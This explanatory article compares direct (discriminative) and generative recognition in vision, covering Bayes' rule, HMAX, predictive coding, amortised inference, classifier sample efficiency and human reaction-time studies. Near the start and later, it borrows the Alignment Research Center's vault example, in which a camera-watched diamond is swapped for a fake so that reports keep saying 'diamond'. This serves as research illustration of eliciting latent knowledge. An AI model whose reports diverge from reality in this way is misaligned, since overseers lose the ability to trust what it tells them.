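# Recognition or simulation: which way of understanding the world applies concepts more faithfully?

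## What is the difference between recognising and simulating, and what makes concept use faithful?

Visual recognition is the process by which a person, an animal or a machine uses the light that reaches it to judge what is there, such as a bear, a chair or a face. Vision scientists have two main accounts of how it works. In the first, the visual system has learned to map images directly to categories. In the second, it has a model of how scenes produce images, and it recognises a thing by working out which scene would have produced the image. The dispute goes back to the nineteenth century and now concerns machines as well as brains, because engineers build both kinds of system and use ordinary words for what they compute.

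*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, builds on a story in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) in which an AI system controls a vault. In the new case, a camera watches a diamond on a pedestal. Between two frames of the video, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake that reflects light in essentially the same way. The picture does not change, so a guard at the monitor keeps calling the object a diamond. The guard is now using the word wrongly, though no one could have done better from the picture alone.

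### Observations, latent variables and Bayes' rule

The terms for such cases come from probability theory. This section follows their use in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024), whose thirteen authors come in roughly equal numbers from the two camps.

An observation, written o, is what a person or system receives from the world, such as an image. A latent variable, written z, is a fact about the scene that the system has to infer from the observation: what kind of object is there, how big it is, how far away. The prior, P(z), is the probability of a scene before anyone looks. The likelihood, P(o|z), is the probability of getting this image if the scene really is z. The viewer wants the reverse, P(z|o), the probability of the scene given the image, which goes by the name of the posterior. Bayes' rule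 connects them:

P(z|o) = P(o|z) × P(z) / P(o)

The denominator, P(o), is the overall probability of the image across all possible scenes. It is the same for every scene, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The odds between two scenes after seeing the image therefore equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

Both camps agree that the visual system estimates z from o, but they disagree about how. In direct recognition, which researchers call discriminative, the system learns P(z|o) itself, without working out how common bears are or what a bear at twenty metres would look like. A generative model consists of the prior and the likelihood, which together give the probability of every pairing of scene and image. As Peters and colleagues point out, this is strictly more information than P(z|o). But to recognise anything, the system still has to invert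 the model, which can take a lot of computation.

### A bear in the forest and a bear in the toy shop

Peters and colleagues explain the problem with a toy world in which a graphics program draws a single bear, either a real one or a teddy. Suppose, for example, that a real bear 2 m tall stands 20 m away, and a teddy bear 0.2 m tall sits 2 m away. Each bear's height is a tenth of its distance, so each takes up an angle of about 5.7 degrees at the eye. If the teddy also has the fur and proportions of a real bear, and the background is blank, the two scenes produce the same image.

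If a real bear and a toy bear produce the same image, the likelihood ratio is 1, and looking at the image doesn't change the odds. The probability that the bear is real stays at its prior, say 0.9 in a forest and 0.05 in a toy shop. The best answer for the same image is therefore "real bear" in the forest and "toy" in the shop, entirely because the priors differ.

Suppose a system that has only ever been in the forest is moved to the shop. If it has a generative model, it only has to change its prior, P(real bear), from 0.9 to 0.05. The likelihood stays the same because optics works the same way in shops. Peters and colleagues make the same point about walking out of a building, which changes the kind of light source, and therefore the prior, but not the physical relation between light and image.

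A system that recognises directly has no such number to change. It learned in the forest to answer "real bear, 0.9" to this image, and it will give the same answer in the shop, because the forest's statistics are mixed in its weights with what it learned about fur and outlines. Its makers could retrain it on examples from the shop. They could also include the background in its input, so that it learns different responses to bears among trees and bears on shelves, which works well for surroundings like those in the training data. Or they could correct the output by hand, dividing the odds of 9 to 1 by the forest's prior odds and multiplying by the shop's, which gives the right answer of 1 to 19. But this last correction requires someone to know both priors, and a prior is half of a generative model.

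The generative system does have an advantage here, but it depends on having a source for the figure of 0.05. If the system has not detected that it is in a toy shop, it will keep the forest's prior and be just as wrong as the other system.

### From Helmholtz and Gibson to "generative" and "discriminative"

The idea that seeing involves inference is usually credited to Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Ibn al-Haytham had it more than 800 years earlier. Helmholtz held that sensations are signs of things, not copies of them, and that the mind gets from sign to thing by learned "unconscious inferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* gives an example from touch. A person holding a pen with several fingers would have exactly the same sensations from two or three separate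 pens. The belief that there is only one depends on knowing that the fingers are too close together for more. The example has the same structure as the bear problem, with knowledge of one's own hand in place of the prior.

Helmholtz's lifelong opponent Ewald Hering thought that the ability to see a spatially ordered world was inborn, and that perception gives direct access to real objects. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because perception could rely on inborn priors rather than direct access.

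The most thorough rejection of inference came from the American psychologist J. J. Gibson. He denied the poverty of the stimulus, the premise that the senses supply too little information to fix what is there. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso, 2018) traces how his view developed. In 1950, after wartime work on aviation, he still took the retinal image as the basic stimulus for vision. Over the next decade he replaced it with the optic array, the structured light that surrounds an observer. In an unpublished manuscript, *"Information" in Visual Theory*, Gibson (1969) distinguished the information in that array from the information in sensory input and complained that theorists confuse the two. On this view, we perceive by picking up what stays constant in the light as we move about. According to Mace, perception so understood involves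 no images or representations, and no contribution from memory or any other cognitive structure.

Gibson's emphasis on movement helps considerably with the bear example. If the viewer steps half a metre to the side, the direction of the teddy would change by about 14 degrees and that of the real bear by about 1.4. If the new view is a hundred times as probable with a teddy as with a real bear, then even in the forest the odds on a real bear drop from 9 to 1 to 9 to 100, a probability of about 0.08. Gibson would not have used this calculation, but it supports his complaint that much of the ambiguity came from keeping the viewer still.

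It does not support the whole theory of direct perception. The Open Encyclopedia objects that the theory has trouble with images that people can see in two ways, and that no one has given a compelling account of how a brain would perceive directly. *Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) argues that natural images are objectively ambiguous, because different objects can give similar images and similar objects can give different ones. Walking round the pedestal also won't expose the robber's fake diamond if it looks real from every side.

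The terms "discriminative" and "generative" came later, from statistics and machine learning, and the meaning of "discriminative" has since changed. Yuille and Kersten explain that it first applied to rules that output a decision, such as "face" or "non-face", without probabilities. Researchers then extended it to any method that approximates the posterior directly. So a discriminative system can estimate a distance instead of sorting things into classes.

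### Direct versus generative is not feedforward versus recurrent

Peters and colleagues list five distinct oppositions that people commonly run together: perception as inference versus Gibson's direct perception, generative versus discriminative models, mental simulation versus association, recurrent versus feedforward networks, and planning with a model of the world versus acting without one. Direct recognition in the modern sense, for example, differs from Gibson's theory because an image classifier has many internal representations, and engineers routinely describe what it does as inference.

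The distinction between feedforward and recurrent networks causes the most trouble. In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output. In a recurrent network, they also travel sideways or back, so the network can revise its answer over time. Peters and colleagues say that this difference does not determine whether a system is generative or direct. Many people assume that feedback marks a generative system and a single quick pass marks a direct one, because the textbook way to invert a generative model is to guess, compare and guess again. But a feedforward network can invert a simple linear generative model exactly and any generative model approximately, as in amortised inference, where engineers train a fast mapping to give the answers that a slow search would give. A recurrent network can also be just a classifier that takes several passes. Yuille and Kersten similarly caution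 that a system can carry out Bayesian inference without analysis by synthesis, in which the system proposes scenes and checks them against the image.

In the extreme case, whether a model counts as recognising or simulating depends only on how it was derived. Peters and colleagues imagine two models with identical weights, which therefore give the same output for every image. One researcher fitted the weights as a plain regression from images to latent variables, and another derived them as the solution to a generative model. So neither a fast response nor a feedback connection in the brain can settle which account is right without further argument.

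Some of the scientists involved doubt that the opposition will last. The Simons Foundation's *Reaching Across the Aisle to Find the Algorithms of Vision* quotes the neuroscientist Niko Kriegeskorte, one of the thirteen: "If you look in more detail, everything crumbles." In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a series of networks that differed only in the balance between generative and discriminative training. On all six tests of resemblance to human vision, the best network used a mixture of the two. This is good evidence that the most human-like systems combine both approaches, but weaker evidence about which systems use concepts correctly, since one that resembled people perfectly would also mistake the fake for a diamond.

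### Ordinary, unusual and deceptive appearances

Faithful concept use means applying a concept to the cases its users mean it to cover, including those where appearances mislead them. What they mean can differ from what they would say on the spot. The guard, for example, means "diamond" to exclude fakes, and would take the word back on learning of the swap.

Three kinds of case test this differently. In a case of ordinary appearance, the thing looks the way such things usually do, for example a well-lit diamond on its pedestal. Any competent method gets these cases right, so we learn little from them.

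In a case of unusual appearance, the object belongs to the category but its image is unlike the usual ones. Peters and colleagues mention chairs and aeroplanes in a rainstorm, behind coloured plastic wrap or under ten feet of cloudy water. They also discuss objects draped in cloth, where people can make out much of an object's shape even though none of its surface is visible. Here the image contains enough information for a viewer who can allow for the cloth. A generative model that includes how cloth falls should have an advantage, though a direct system might also succeed if the features it learned from ordinary images work for draped objects too.

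Deceptive appearance is the reverse case, in which an unusual object produces the usual image. If the fake is good enough, P(o|diamond) equals P(o|fake), so the image doesn't change the odds under either method, and other evidence is needed. Suppose that one diamond in a thousand is swapped for a fake, and that a log shows the vault door opening at three in the morning, which is 500 times as probable if there was a swap. The probability of a fake then rises to about one in three.

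A generative model can make that calculation only if its possible scenes include a fake diamond. Yuille and Kersten illustrate the difficulty with a world of letters. If letters are the only objects, images are easy to interpret. If the world also contains loose fragments of letters, what looks like a B partly hidden by a bar may be a few fragments that happen to line up with the bar. A model that contains only letters will still classify the image as a B, with no indication of uncertainty. Enlarging the model's vocabulary makes its interpretations less certain and the model harder to run, but it can't get such cases right otherwise.

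Faithfulness also depends on which concept the users had in mind. The Alignment Research Center considers a replica of a diamond that matches the original down to the position of each atom. The replica is a diamond by any ordinary standard, but it is not the owner's diamond, and the owner may care about the difference. A system that counts the replica as the owner's could be faithful to the concept "a diamond" but not to "my diamond".

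A method may therefore do very well on unusual appearances and fail on deceptive ones. For example, a system might be able to recognise a chair under a sheet from the folds in the cloth. If someone bends a wire frame into the outline of a chair and drapes the same sheet over it, the folds will be the same, and a system that has never had reason to consider wire frames will report a chair.

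## How does each method get from an image to a concept?

Suppose a system reports a chair under a sheet when there is only a bent wire frame. A classifier may have matched the folds to folds that people had labelled "chair". A system that searches for an object to explain the folds may have tried a chair, found that it accounted for them, and stopped. The methods differ in what they store, what they compute when an image arrives, and at what stage they use the word "chair".

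### Direct recognition: filters, pooling and a readout

HMAX, a 1999 model of object recognition in the cortex, is a simple example of direct recognition. According to Maxlab, the Georgetown University laboratory that bases its research on HMAX, the name stands for "Hierarchical Model and X" and came from a commentary on the paper that introduced the model.

HMAX alternates layers of two kinds of unit. The first kind compares a small patch of the image with a stored template by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. The earliest templates are edges at four orientations. The second kind takes the outputs of neighbouring units that share a template and passes on only the largest. The next pair of layers does the same for combinations of edges, over larger areas. At the top, a unit compares the list of feature strengths with the list that one view of one object produced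 during training.

Taking the largest output makes the system tolerant of position. Suppose four neighbouring units all have the template for a vertical edge, and an edge produces outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. The largest output stays at 0.9 if the edge moves slightly and another of the four units responds most. Adding the outputs would also tolerate the shift, but it would confuse edges with clutter. A messy patch that produces 0.3 at all four units has a sum of 1.2, which is more than the edge's 1.1.

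In the original model, only the connections to the top units depended on training. Serre (2006) extended the model with a large vocabulary of shape features learned from natural images, without labels. In a modern deep network, labels are used to train every layer. For each training image, the training program computes the probability the network assigns to the correct label, then changes every weight slightly to raise that probability.

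The word enters at the last step, the readout. Each label k has its own set of weights, which turn the features into a score s_k, and the network converts the scores into probabilities:

P(z = k | o) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If the scores for diamond, glass and quartz are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed labels, so a network shown a plastic gem will still divide all the probability among diamond, glass and quartz. If the people who labelled the training images could not tell two kinds of stone apart, their labels contain no information about the difference.

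Recognition takes the same amount of computation whether an image is clear or confusing. A first layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, has 1,728 weights. Applying the filters at every position of a 224 by 224 pixel image takes about 87 million multiplications. Most of the work comes earlier, in collecting labels and training.

### Analysis by synthesis: propose, render, compare, revise

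Here the system stores a prior over scenes and a renderer, g(z), which turns a description of a scene into an image. If the camera adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each measurement, the posterior is

P(z|o) ∝ P(z) × exp(−‖o − g(z)‖² / 2σ²)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and ‖o − g(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the image and the rendering. Given an image, the system proposes a scene, renders it, compares the rendering with the image, and revises the proposal.

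Suppose a bear stands at a known distance, where each metre of height takes up 50 pixels. The bear measures 80 pixels in the image, with a measurement error of 5 pixels. Bears in the area average 2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Taking logarithms and dropping constants gives each proposed height z a score of −(80 − 50z)²/50 − (z − 2)²/0.08. A simple search might go as follows.

| Proposed height | Rendered height | Penalty for mismatch | Penalty from prior | Score | Decision |
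|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 100 pixels | 8.0 | 0 | −8.0 | start here |
| 1.8 m | 90 pixels | 2.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | keep |
| 1.6 m | 80 pixels | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | keep |
| 1.4 m | 70 pixels | 2.0 | 4.5 | −6.5 | go back |
| 1.7 m | 85 pixels | 0.5 | 1.1 | −1.6 | keep |

Smaller steps lead to 1.68 m. That is slightly taller than the bear that would match the image exactly, because bears of 1.6 m are uncommon.

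Once the system has a height, it still has to decide which concept applies. Suppose the object could also be a statue of a bear, statues average 1.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and real bears outnumber statues by nine to one. To choose between the two, the system has to add up, for each one, the probability of the image over all possible heights. With these numbers, the image is about 7.8 times as probable for a statue, so the odds on a real bear fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.15 to 1, a probability of 0.53. Researchers also use diffusion models, a type of image generator, as classifiers by comparing how well each label accounts for an image.

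The difficulty is the number of unknowns. The face model in *Efficient analysis-by-synthesis in vision* (Yildirim, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) has more than 400, covering shape, texture, lighting and pose. Trying ten values of each in every combination would take more than 10⁴⁰⁰ renderings. *Picture* (Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, 2015) gives slow inference and the amount of engineering each new problem requires as reasons why generative methods had spread less widely than discriminative ones.

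Practical systems therefore sample. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) proposes random changes, accepting every improvement and occasionally a change for the worse. In the bear search, it would accept the move from 1.6 to 1.4 m with probability e^−4.5, or about 1 per cent. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each height matches the posterior, which gives the uncertainty as well as the best answer.

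It also helps to start with good proposals. Yuille and Kersten describe a system in which quick detectors propose what might be present and a generative model checks the proposals. In one example, the detected bars could belong to an E, an F or a set of parallel lines, and the system selects the F because it accounts for almost all of them. In a street photograph, a detector detects a face in tree bark, but the system rejects the face because a tree explains that part of the image better.

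In these systems, a programmer decides which component of the model represents a face and which represents a tree. Words such as "face" therefore apply to causes in the scene, but only to those the programmer thought to include.

### Predictive coding: search by a network

Predictive coding performs a similar search without a graphics program or a list of proposals. The standard version is the Rao–Ballard model of 1999. One group of units holds the current estimate, r. Feedback connections with weights U turn the estimate into a prediction of the image, which in the simplest case is Ur. Error units compute the difference between image and prediction, o − Ur. A second set of error units compares r with r_td, the estimate that the level above predicts. The network then changes r according to both errors:

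dr/dt = k [ Uᵀ(o − Ur)/σ² + (r_td − r)/σ_td² ]

Uᵀ carries the image error back through the same weights, k sets how fast r changes, and the two variances determine how much each error counts. The full equation also allows for a nonlinear response and a separate prior on r.

For the bear, U is 50, σ² is 25, r_td is 2 and σ_td² is 0.04. Starting at 2 m, the network predicts 100 pixels, so the image error is −20 and contributes 50 × (−20)/25 = −40. The estimate equals r_td, so the second term is zero. With k at 0.004, the estimate moves to 1.84 m, then to 1.76 and 1.72, and approaches 1.68, the answer the search found. Both errors remain at 1.68 m. The prediction is still 4 pixels too tall, but the pull towards a shorter bear (−8) balances the pull back towards the average (+8).

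The network learns by changing U in proportion to the error multiplied by r, so each connection's change depends only on the activity at its two ends. This local rule appeals to neuroscientists, who have looked for error units in the cortex. Recognition takes several cycles for each image, and the network settles on one estimate instead of a full distribution. If two different scenes explain the image well, it may settle on the worse one.

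This kind of learning uses no labels, so it doesn't connect any unit with a word. Before the model can apply "bear", someone has to build in a top-level unit for bears or train a readout on labelled examples.

### Amortised inference: doing the search in advance

The bear example can do without the search altogether. Setting the change in r to zero and solving gives

estimated height = 0.016 × (height in pixels) + 0.4

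For 80 pixels, the result is 1.68 m. Once someone has worked out this rule, each new image takes one multiplication and one addition. For most generative models, the algebra is impossible, but engineers can train a network to approximate the rule.

The Helmholtz machine of 1995 was an early system of this kind. It stores generative weights, which run from hidden causes to images, and recognition weights, which run from images to causes. 100 hidden units that are each on or off give 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible explanations of an image, so the machine cannot add up all their probabilities. The wake-sleep algorithm trains it in two alternating phases. In the wake phase, the recognition weights assign causes to a real image, and training adjusts the generative weights to make the image more probable given those causes. In the sleep phase, the generative weights produce an image from randomly chosen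 causes, and training adjusts the recognition weights to recover those causes, which are known because the machine made the image from them.

A variational autoencoder also has two parts, an encoder and a decoder, but trains them together. It raises a lower bound on the log probability of each image:

log P(o) ≥ E_q[log P(o|z)] − KL(q(z|o) ‖ P(z))

Here q(z|o) is the encoder's approximation to the posterior. The first term on the right measures how well the decoder can reproduce the image from the encoder's output. The second penalises differences between q and the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the same divergence between q and the true posterior, so a better encoder makes the bound tighter.

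On its own, the encoder maps images directly to latent variables, so Peters and colleagues describe it as a discriminative model whose answers approximate the posterior of a generative one. These latent variables have no names, so an engineer who wants the system to say "diamond" usually trains a readout from them on labelled images. A system can therefore have a generative model of the world and still depend on direct recognition to put words to images.

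A graphics engine avoids this problem because its programmers have already named the variables. Yildirim and colleagues used a face model based on laser scans of 200 people, with 200 numbers for shape and 200 for texture. They generated 300 faces and rendered each under 225 combinations of pose and lighting, producing 67,500 images. They ran these through a network already trained on ordinary photographs and selected the units that responded more to faces than to scrambled faces. They then fitted simple mappings from those units to the engine's variables. No one had to label the images, because the engine had made each from known values. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing* (2020), Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues later proposed a faster and more neurally plausible model of this kind.

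Amortised inference does most of its computation during training, and the network's answers are reliable only for images like those it trained on. The 2015 face network trained on poses and lighting that the engine could produce, but not on faces behind window blinds.

### Hybrids: a fast guess, then refinement

The 2015 face system kept the network's estimates of pose and lighting and used MCMC to improve those of shape and texture. Starting from the network's estimates, the search came close to its best score in fewer than 20 rounds, whereas searches from random starting points took tens or hundreds.

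To compare the system with people, Yildirim and colleagues showed 24 participants 96 pairs of pictures and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The first picture was a well-lit frontal view, and the second had a different pose, different lighting or both. People and the system were both right 78 per cent of the time. A network tuned directly on faces from the same engine was right 86 per cent of the time, but its internal measure of similarity was worse than the system's at predicting which pairs people would judge to be the same. This is some evidence that people recover more about a face than its identity. The match at 78 per cent is less impressive, because the researchers counted every noisy run of the search as a separate participant. When they averaged the runs for each image, the system rose to 89 per cent. The faces also came from the system's own generative model.

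In *iterative amortised inference*, which Peters and colleagues trace to work from 2018, the network learns how to refine its interpretation of an image. It takes the image and its current interpretation and returns a better one, and it can repeat this. In predictive coding, a fixed equation determines each step. In the bear example, a network that had learned to take steps twice as long would go from 2 m to 1.68 m in one step.

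Peters and colleagues also consider dividing the work by level. A direct stage would summarise the image, leaving out details such as contrast and shiny reflections, and a generative stage would search for the scene that explains the summary. The search would need less computation, but it could not recover the omitted details. Reflections, for example, are a nuisance when recognising most objects but may be the best evidence for identifying a gemstone. Peters and colleagues doubt that the visual system is divided in this way, since both kinds of computation could be useful at every level.

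A hybrid also needs a rule for when to stop. Yuille and Kersten suggest that if the quick detectors respond strongly enough, the system can accept their answer without checking it. This saves time on ordinary images, but a good imitation also triggers a strong, immediate response, so the system would skip the check that might have revealed the imitation's flaws.

### How many examples does each kind of classifier need?

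The methods also differ in how much data they need. By the end of the 1990s most researchers preferred discriminative classifiers, partly because the statistician Vladimir Vapnik had advised solving a problem directly rather than solving a more general one first. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) showed that this advice can be wrong when data are scarce.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are classifiers that both separate categories with a linear boundary. Naive Bayes, which is generative, counts how often each feature occurs in each category and combines the frequencies as if the features were independent within a category. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, adjusts its weights to predict the category directly.

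Ng and Jordan proved that, on tasks with two categories and n features, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes when data is unlimited. They also proved that logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to n to get near its best performance, while naive Bayes may need a number proportional only to log n. If the number of features rises from a thousand to a million, the first requirement grows a thousandfold and the second only doubles. The second requirement grows slowly because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately, and the chance that any one estimate is far off falls exponentially as examples accumulate. A little more data is therefore enough for many more features.

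The logarithmic result depends on several assumptions:

- Neither category is extremely rare.
- No feature is almost always present or almost always absent within a category.
- A fixed share of the features carries information about the category.
- The total evidence seldom comes out near zero, where a small error in the estimates would change the answer. This holds if the features really are independent within each category, and can hold if they depend on one another only mildly.

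Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 public datasets, averaging the results across 1,000 random splits into training and test examples. Naive Bayes generally did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number grew. On a few datasets, mostly small ones, logistic regression never caught up.

Later work supports part of the pattern. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the proof to more than two categories and to the loss function used in practice to train logistic regression. They also trained both classifiers on features from large vision networks, and naive Bayes approached its best performance faster in every setting. The crossover appeared with networks that had been trained on labels. For text, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, found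 that the two phases vary across modern architectures. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, used further data and simulations to question whether there are two distinct phases at all.

Generative models don't always learn from fewer examples. The statistician Bradley Efron had earlier found only a modest difference in efficiency between logistic regression and a generative model. As Ng and Jordan explain, Efron's generative model had to estimate how every feature varies with every other, which is impossible with fewer examples than features. Naive Bayes learns quickly because it assumes the features are independent within each class, so it has less to estimate. If that assumption is false, naive Bayes can make errors that no amount of data removes. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) notes that logistic regression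 also makes an assumption, about how the odds depend on the features. A vision system with a renderer makes assumptions about optics and the shapes of things, and it can learn quickly if they are right.

### Why the answers may not reveal the method

The rule for the bear's height can be derived or fitted, and both methods can give the same weights. Suppose a second engineer, without using a prior, photographs thousands of bears at the same distance, measures them, and fits a straight line from pixels to metres. With enough data, the line will also be 0.016 × pixels + 0.4. Similarly for classifiers, *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) shows that logistic regression is a special case of naive Bayes used discriminatively, and concludes that the usual definitions do not divide models into two separate families.

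The answers agree because both engineers are trying to compute the posterior, and a given world has only one correct posterior. The better the two methods work, the more their answers agree. Evidence about the method therefore has to come from where they fail, how long they take, how they respond to a change, or what they contain.

Even knowing what information a system contains may not tell us which method it uses. Peters and colleagues imagine a system with a direct mapping from images to latent variables and a separate component that computes P(o), the overall probability of an image. Together they hold all the information in a generative model, but the system uses only the direct mapping for recognition. Conversely, a recurrent network trained only on labels could in principle learn to search a generative model internally.

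Changing the surroundings, as in the move from the forest to the toy shop, is more informative but not conclusive, because a direct system may have learned to use the background and a generative one may keep its old prior. To be sure which method a system uses, an examiner would have to find the prior inside the system, change it, and see whether the answers change accordingly. This is easy with a program that has labeled parts, but much harder with a trained network or a brain.

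## What does human behaviour show about how people recognise things?

Psychologists cannot change a prior in someone's brain, so they change the picture, or how long people see it, and record how quickly and accurately people answer. If recognition is a single pass through a learned mapping, it should be fast, take about the same time for every image, and do badly on images unlike the ones people have learned from. A search for the scene that explains the image should be slower, especially for difficult images, but cope better with unusual ones.

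### How quickly can people recognise a photograph?

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only if the picture contained an animal. The participants had never seen the photographs before, yet they were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median response time of 445 milliseconds. Moving the hand takes up part of that time, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. After about 150 milliseconds, the activity began to differ between pictures with an animal and pictures without one. In that time the signal also had to travel from the eye through several areas of the cortex, which left little time for proposing scenes and checking them.

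The photograph was on the screen for only 20 milliseconds, but the brain can keep working on an image after it has gone. Experimenters therefore often follow the image with a mask, a strongly patterned picture that interrupts the processing. In *The time course of visual processing* (Bacon-Macé et al., 2005), 16 people did the animal task with photographs shown for about 6 milliseconds. When the mask came 6 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, they were right 51.9 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. When it came at 44 milliseconds they were right 85.6 per cent of the time, and at 106 milliseconds 91.4 per cent, but the difference between these last two results was not statistically reliable. So people take in most of what they need for this task in the first 44 milliseconds, although later areas of the brain may still be working on it after that.

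In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) showed people six or twelve photographs in a row, each immediately replacing the one before, a method called rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP). People had to say whether one matched a short description, such as "bear catching fish". They did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds per picture, and even when they read the description only after the pictures had gone. Potter and colleagues cite an estimate that a signal needs at least 50 milliseconds to travel up through the visual areas and back, and conclude that a single forward pass can be enough to identify a picture.

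Later evidence has weakened the case for the 13-millisecond figure. Photographs mask a target unevenly, because a patch of plain sky hardly disturbs the image before it. When other researchers repeated the experiment with masks made of only coloured lines, they found no sign that people could detect the target at 13 or 27 milliseconds, though people still could at 53. This removes the most striking evidence that recognition takes a single pass, but it doesn't show that people need feedback, since a purely feedforward system might also need 50 milliseconds of input.

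Supporters of direct recognition can still point to how well people recognise masked images. Peters and colleagues explain that a mask seems to block signals returning from later visual areas to earlier ones, while letting the first wave of activity continue forwards. If people can recognise most things under those conditions, they don't seem to need the return signals.

A defender of the generative view can reply that these experiments mostly used clear photographs, for which the prior hardly matters. Suppose a photograph shows a bear with a sewn-on label, and this image is 10,000 times as probable if the bear is a toy as it is if the bear is real. In the forest, where the prior probability of a real bear is 0.9, the probability that this one is a toy is 0.999. In the toy shop, where the prior is 0.05, it is above 0.99999. A system that ignored the prior would also answer "toy", so images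 like this can't show whether people use one.

The speed results are evidence against a slow search on every image. If each round of proposing and checking took 50 milliseconds, 20 rounds would take a second, more than twice the median response time in the animal task. The results are compatible with amortised inference, which does its searching in advance, and with a hybrid that searches only when the first guess is poor.

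### Why do some images take longer?

In an online experiment described in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw an image for 100 milliseconds reached 92 per cent of their accuracy at two seconds. Typical errors involved objects in odd poses, such as the underside of a car, or objects cut off by the edge of the image.

People also take longer to recognise difficult images, and they make more mistakes when they have to hurry. A network with a fixed number of layers doesn't predict either effect, because it does the same amount of computation for every image. But a direct system needs only a small addition to predict both. The response at each stage might build up gradually, so that weak evidence takes longer to have an effect. Or a recurrent classifier might make repeated passes until one label's probability exceeds, say, 0.9, which could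 take one pass for an ordinary chair and five for a chair seen from below. According to Peters and colleagues, the models that best match the accuracy and reaction times of people and monkeys on difficult images are still discriminative, though often recurrent.

*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017) describes a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with a loop added among the units of one of its highest layers. With the loop, the network came close to human accuracy on partly hidden objects, and it improved with each step. Backward masking impaired it, as it does people. The loop worked on the network's features and rendered no images, so neither needing extra time nor being impaired by a mask is a sure sign of analysis by synthesis.

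In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured how much the extra time helps. They rendered 51 everyday objects both upright and at odd angles, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture. They gave the same choices to five of the vision networks that had done best on odd poses in earlier tests.

| Viewer | Correct, upright | Correct, unusual pose |
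|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms and a mask | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms and a mask | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The test was somewhat biased against the networks, because the researchers had deliberately included poses that another network, EfficientNet, got wrong. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80 per cent, still well below people with unlimited time, who got nearly all of them right.

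People at 40 milliseconds and feedforward networks got different pictures wrong, so their similar results in the last two rows don't show that they recognise things in the same way. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches. People who glimpsed a jellyfish often chose "lampshade", which fits its general shape and colour. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on details. In 2016, *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* reported a similar mismatch, with networks as accurate as people under brief viewing but wrong about different images.

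Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people might use the extra time to collect more evidence, send signals round loops within the visual system, or involve other parts of the brain, for example to move their eyes over the object. Other parts of the brain probably become involved too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The other two possibilities are compatible with either account. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model trained on both images and text, was right on 97.7 per cent of the unusual poses, so the other networks' failures may have come from their training rather than from direct recognition itself.

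### Objects under cloth and two-tone pictures

The most detailed behavioural evidence for simulation comes from a study of how people recognise objects covered with cloth. In *3D Shape Perception Integrates Intuitive Physics and Analysis-by-Synthesis*, Yildirim, Siegel and colleagues (2023) showed people a picture of a draped object, such as a chair or an aeroplane, and asked which of two uncovered objects, pictured in different orientations, was under the cloth. In half of the 120 trials, both candidates came from the same category, so recognising the category was not enough to choose correctly. Participants had one second, two seconds or as long as they liked. Other participants did the task without the cloth.

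The researchers compared people with four models:

- The first direct model was AlexNet, trained on ordinary photographs. It chose the candidate whose features were most like those of the draped object.
- The second was the same network with further training on thousands of examples of the matching task.
- The hybrid model proposed a shape and an orientation, simulated a cloth falling over it, rendered the result and compared it with the picture. It made the comparison using AlexNet's features, and used the results of all its earlier proposals to choose the next one.
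- The more purely generative model worked in the same way but compared the pictures pixel by pixel.

People did better than chance in every condition, even when they had one second to choose between two objects of the same category. The first direct model was at chance on these harder, same-category trials when they involved cloth. Further training helped it mainly when the objects came from different categories, and it stayed close to chance on the harder trials.

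The hybrid came closest to people overall. Its accuracy best matched theirs after 48 steps when they had one second, after 80 when they had two seconds, and after 110 when they had unlimited time. When people had unlimited time, their accuracy on individual draped trials correlated with the hybrid's at 0.62, and they tended to take longer on the trials where it needed more steps. The pixel model was less like people. On the harder trials it did equally well with and without cloth, whereas people did worse with cloth.

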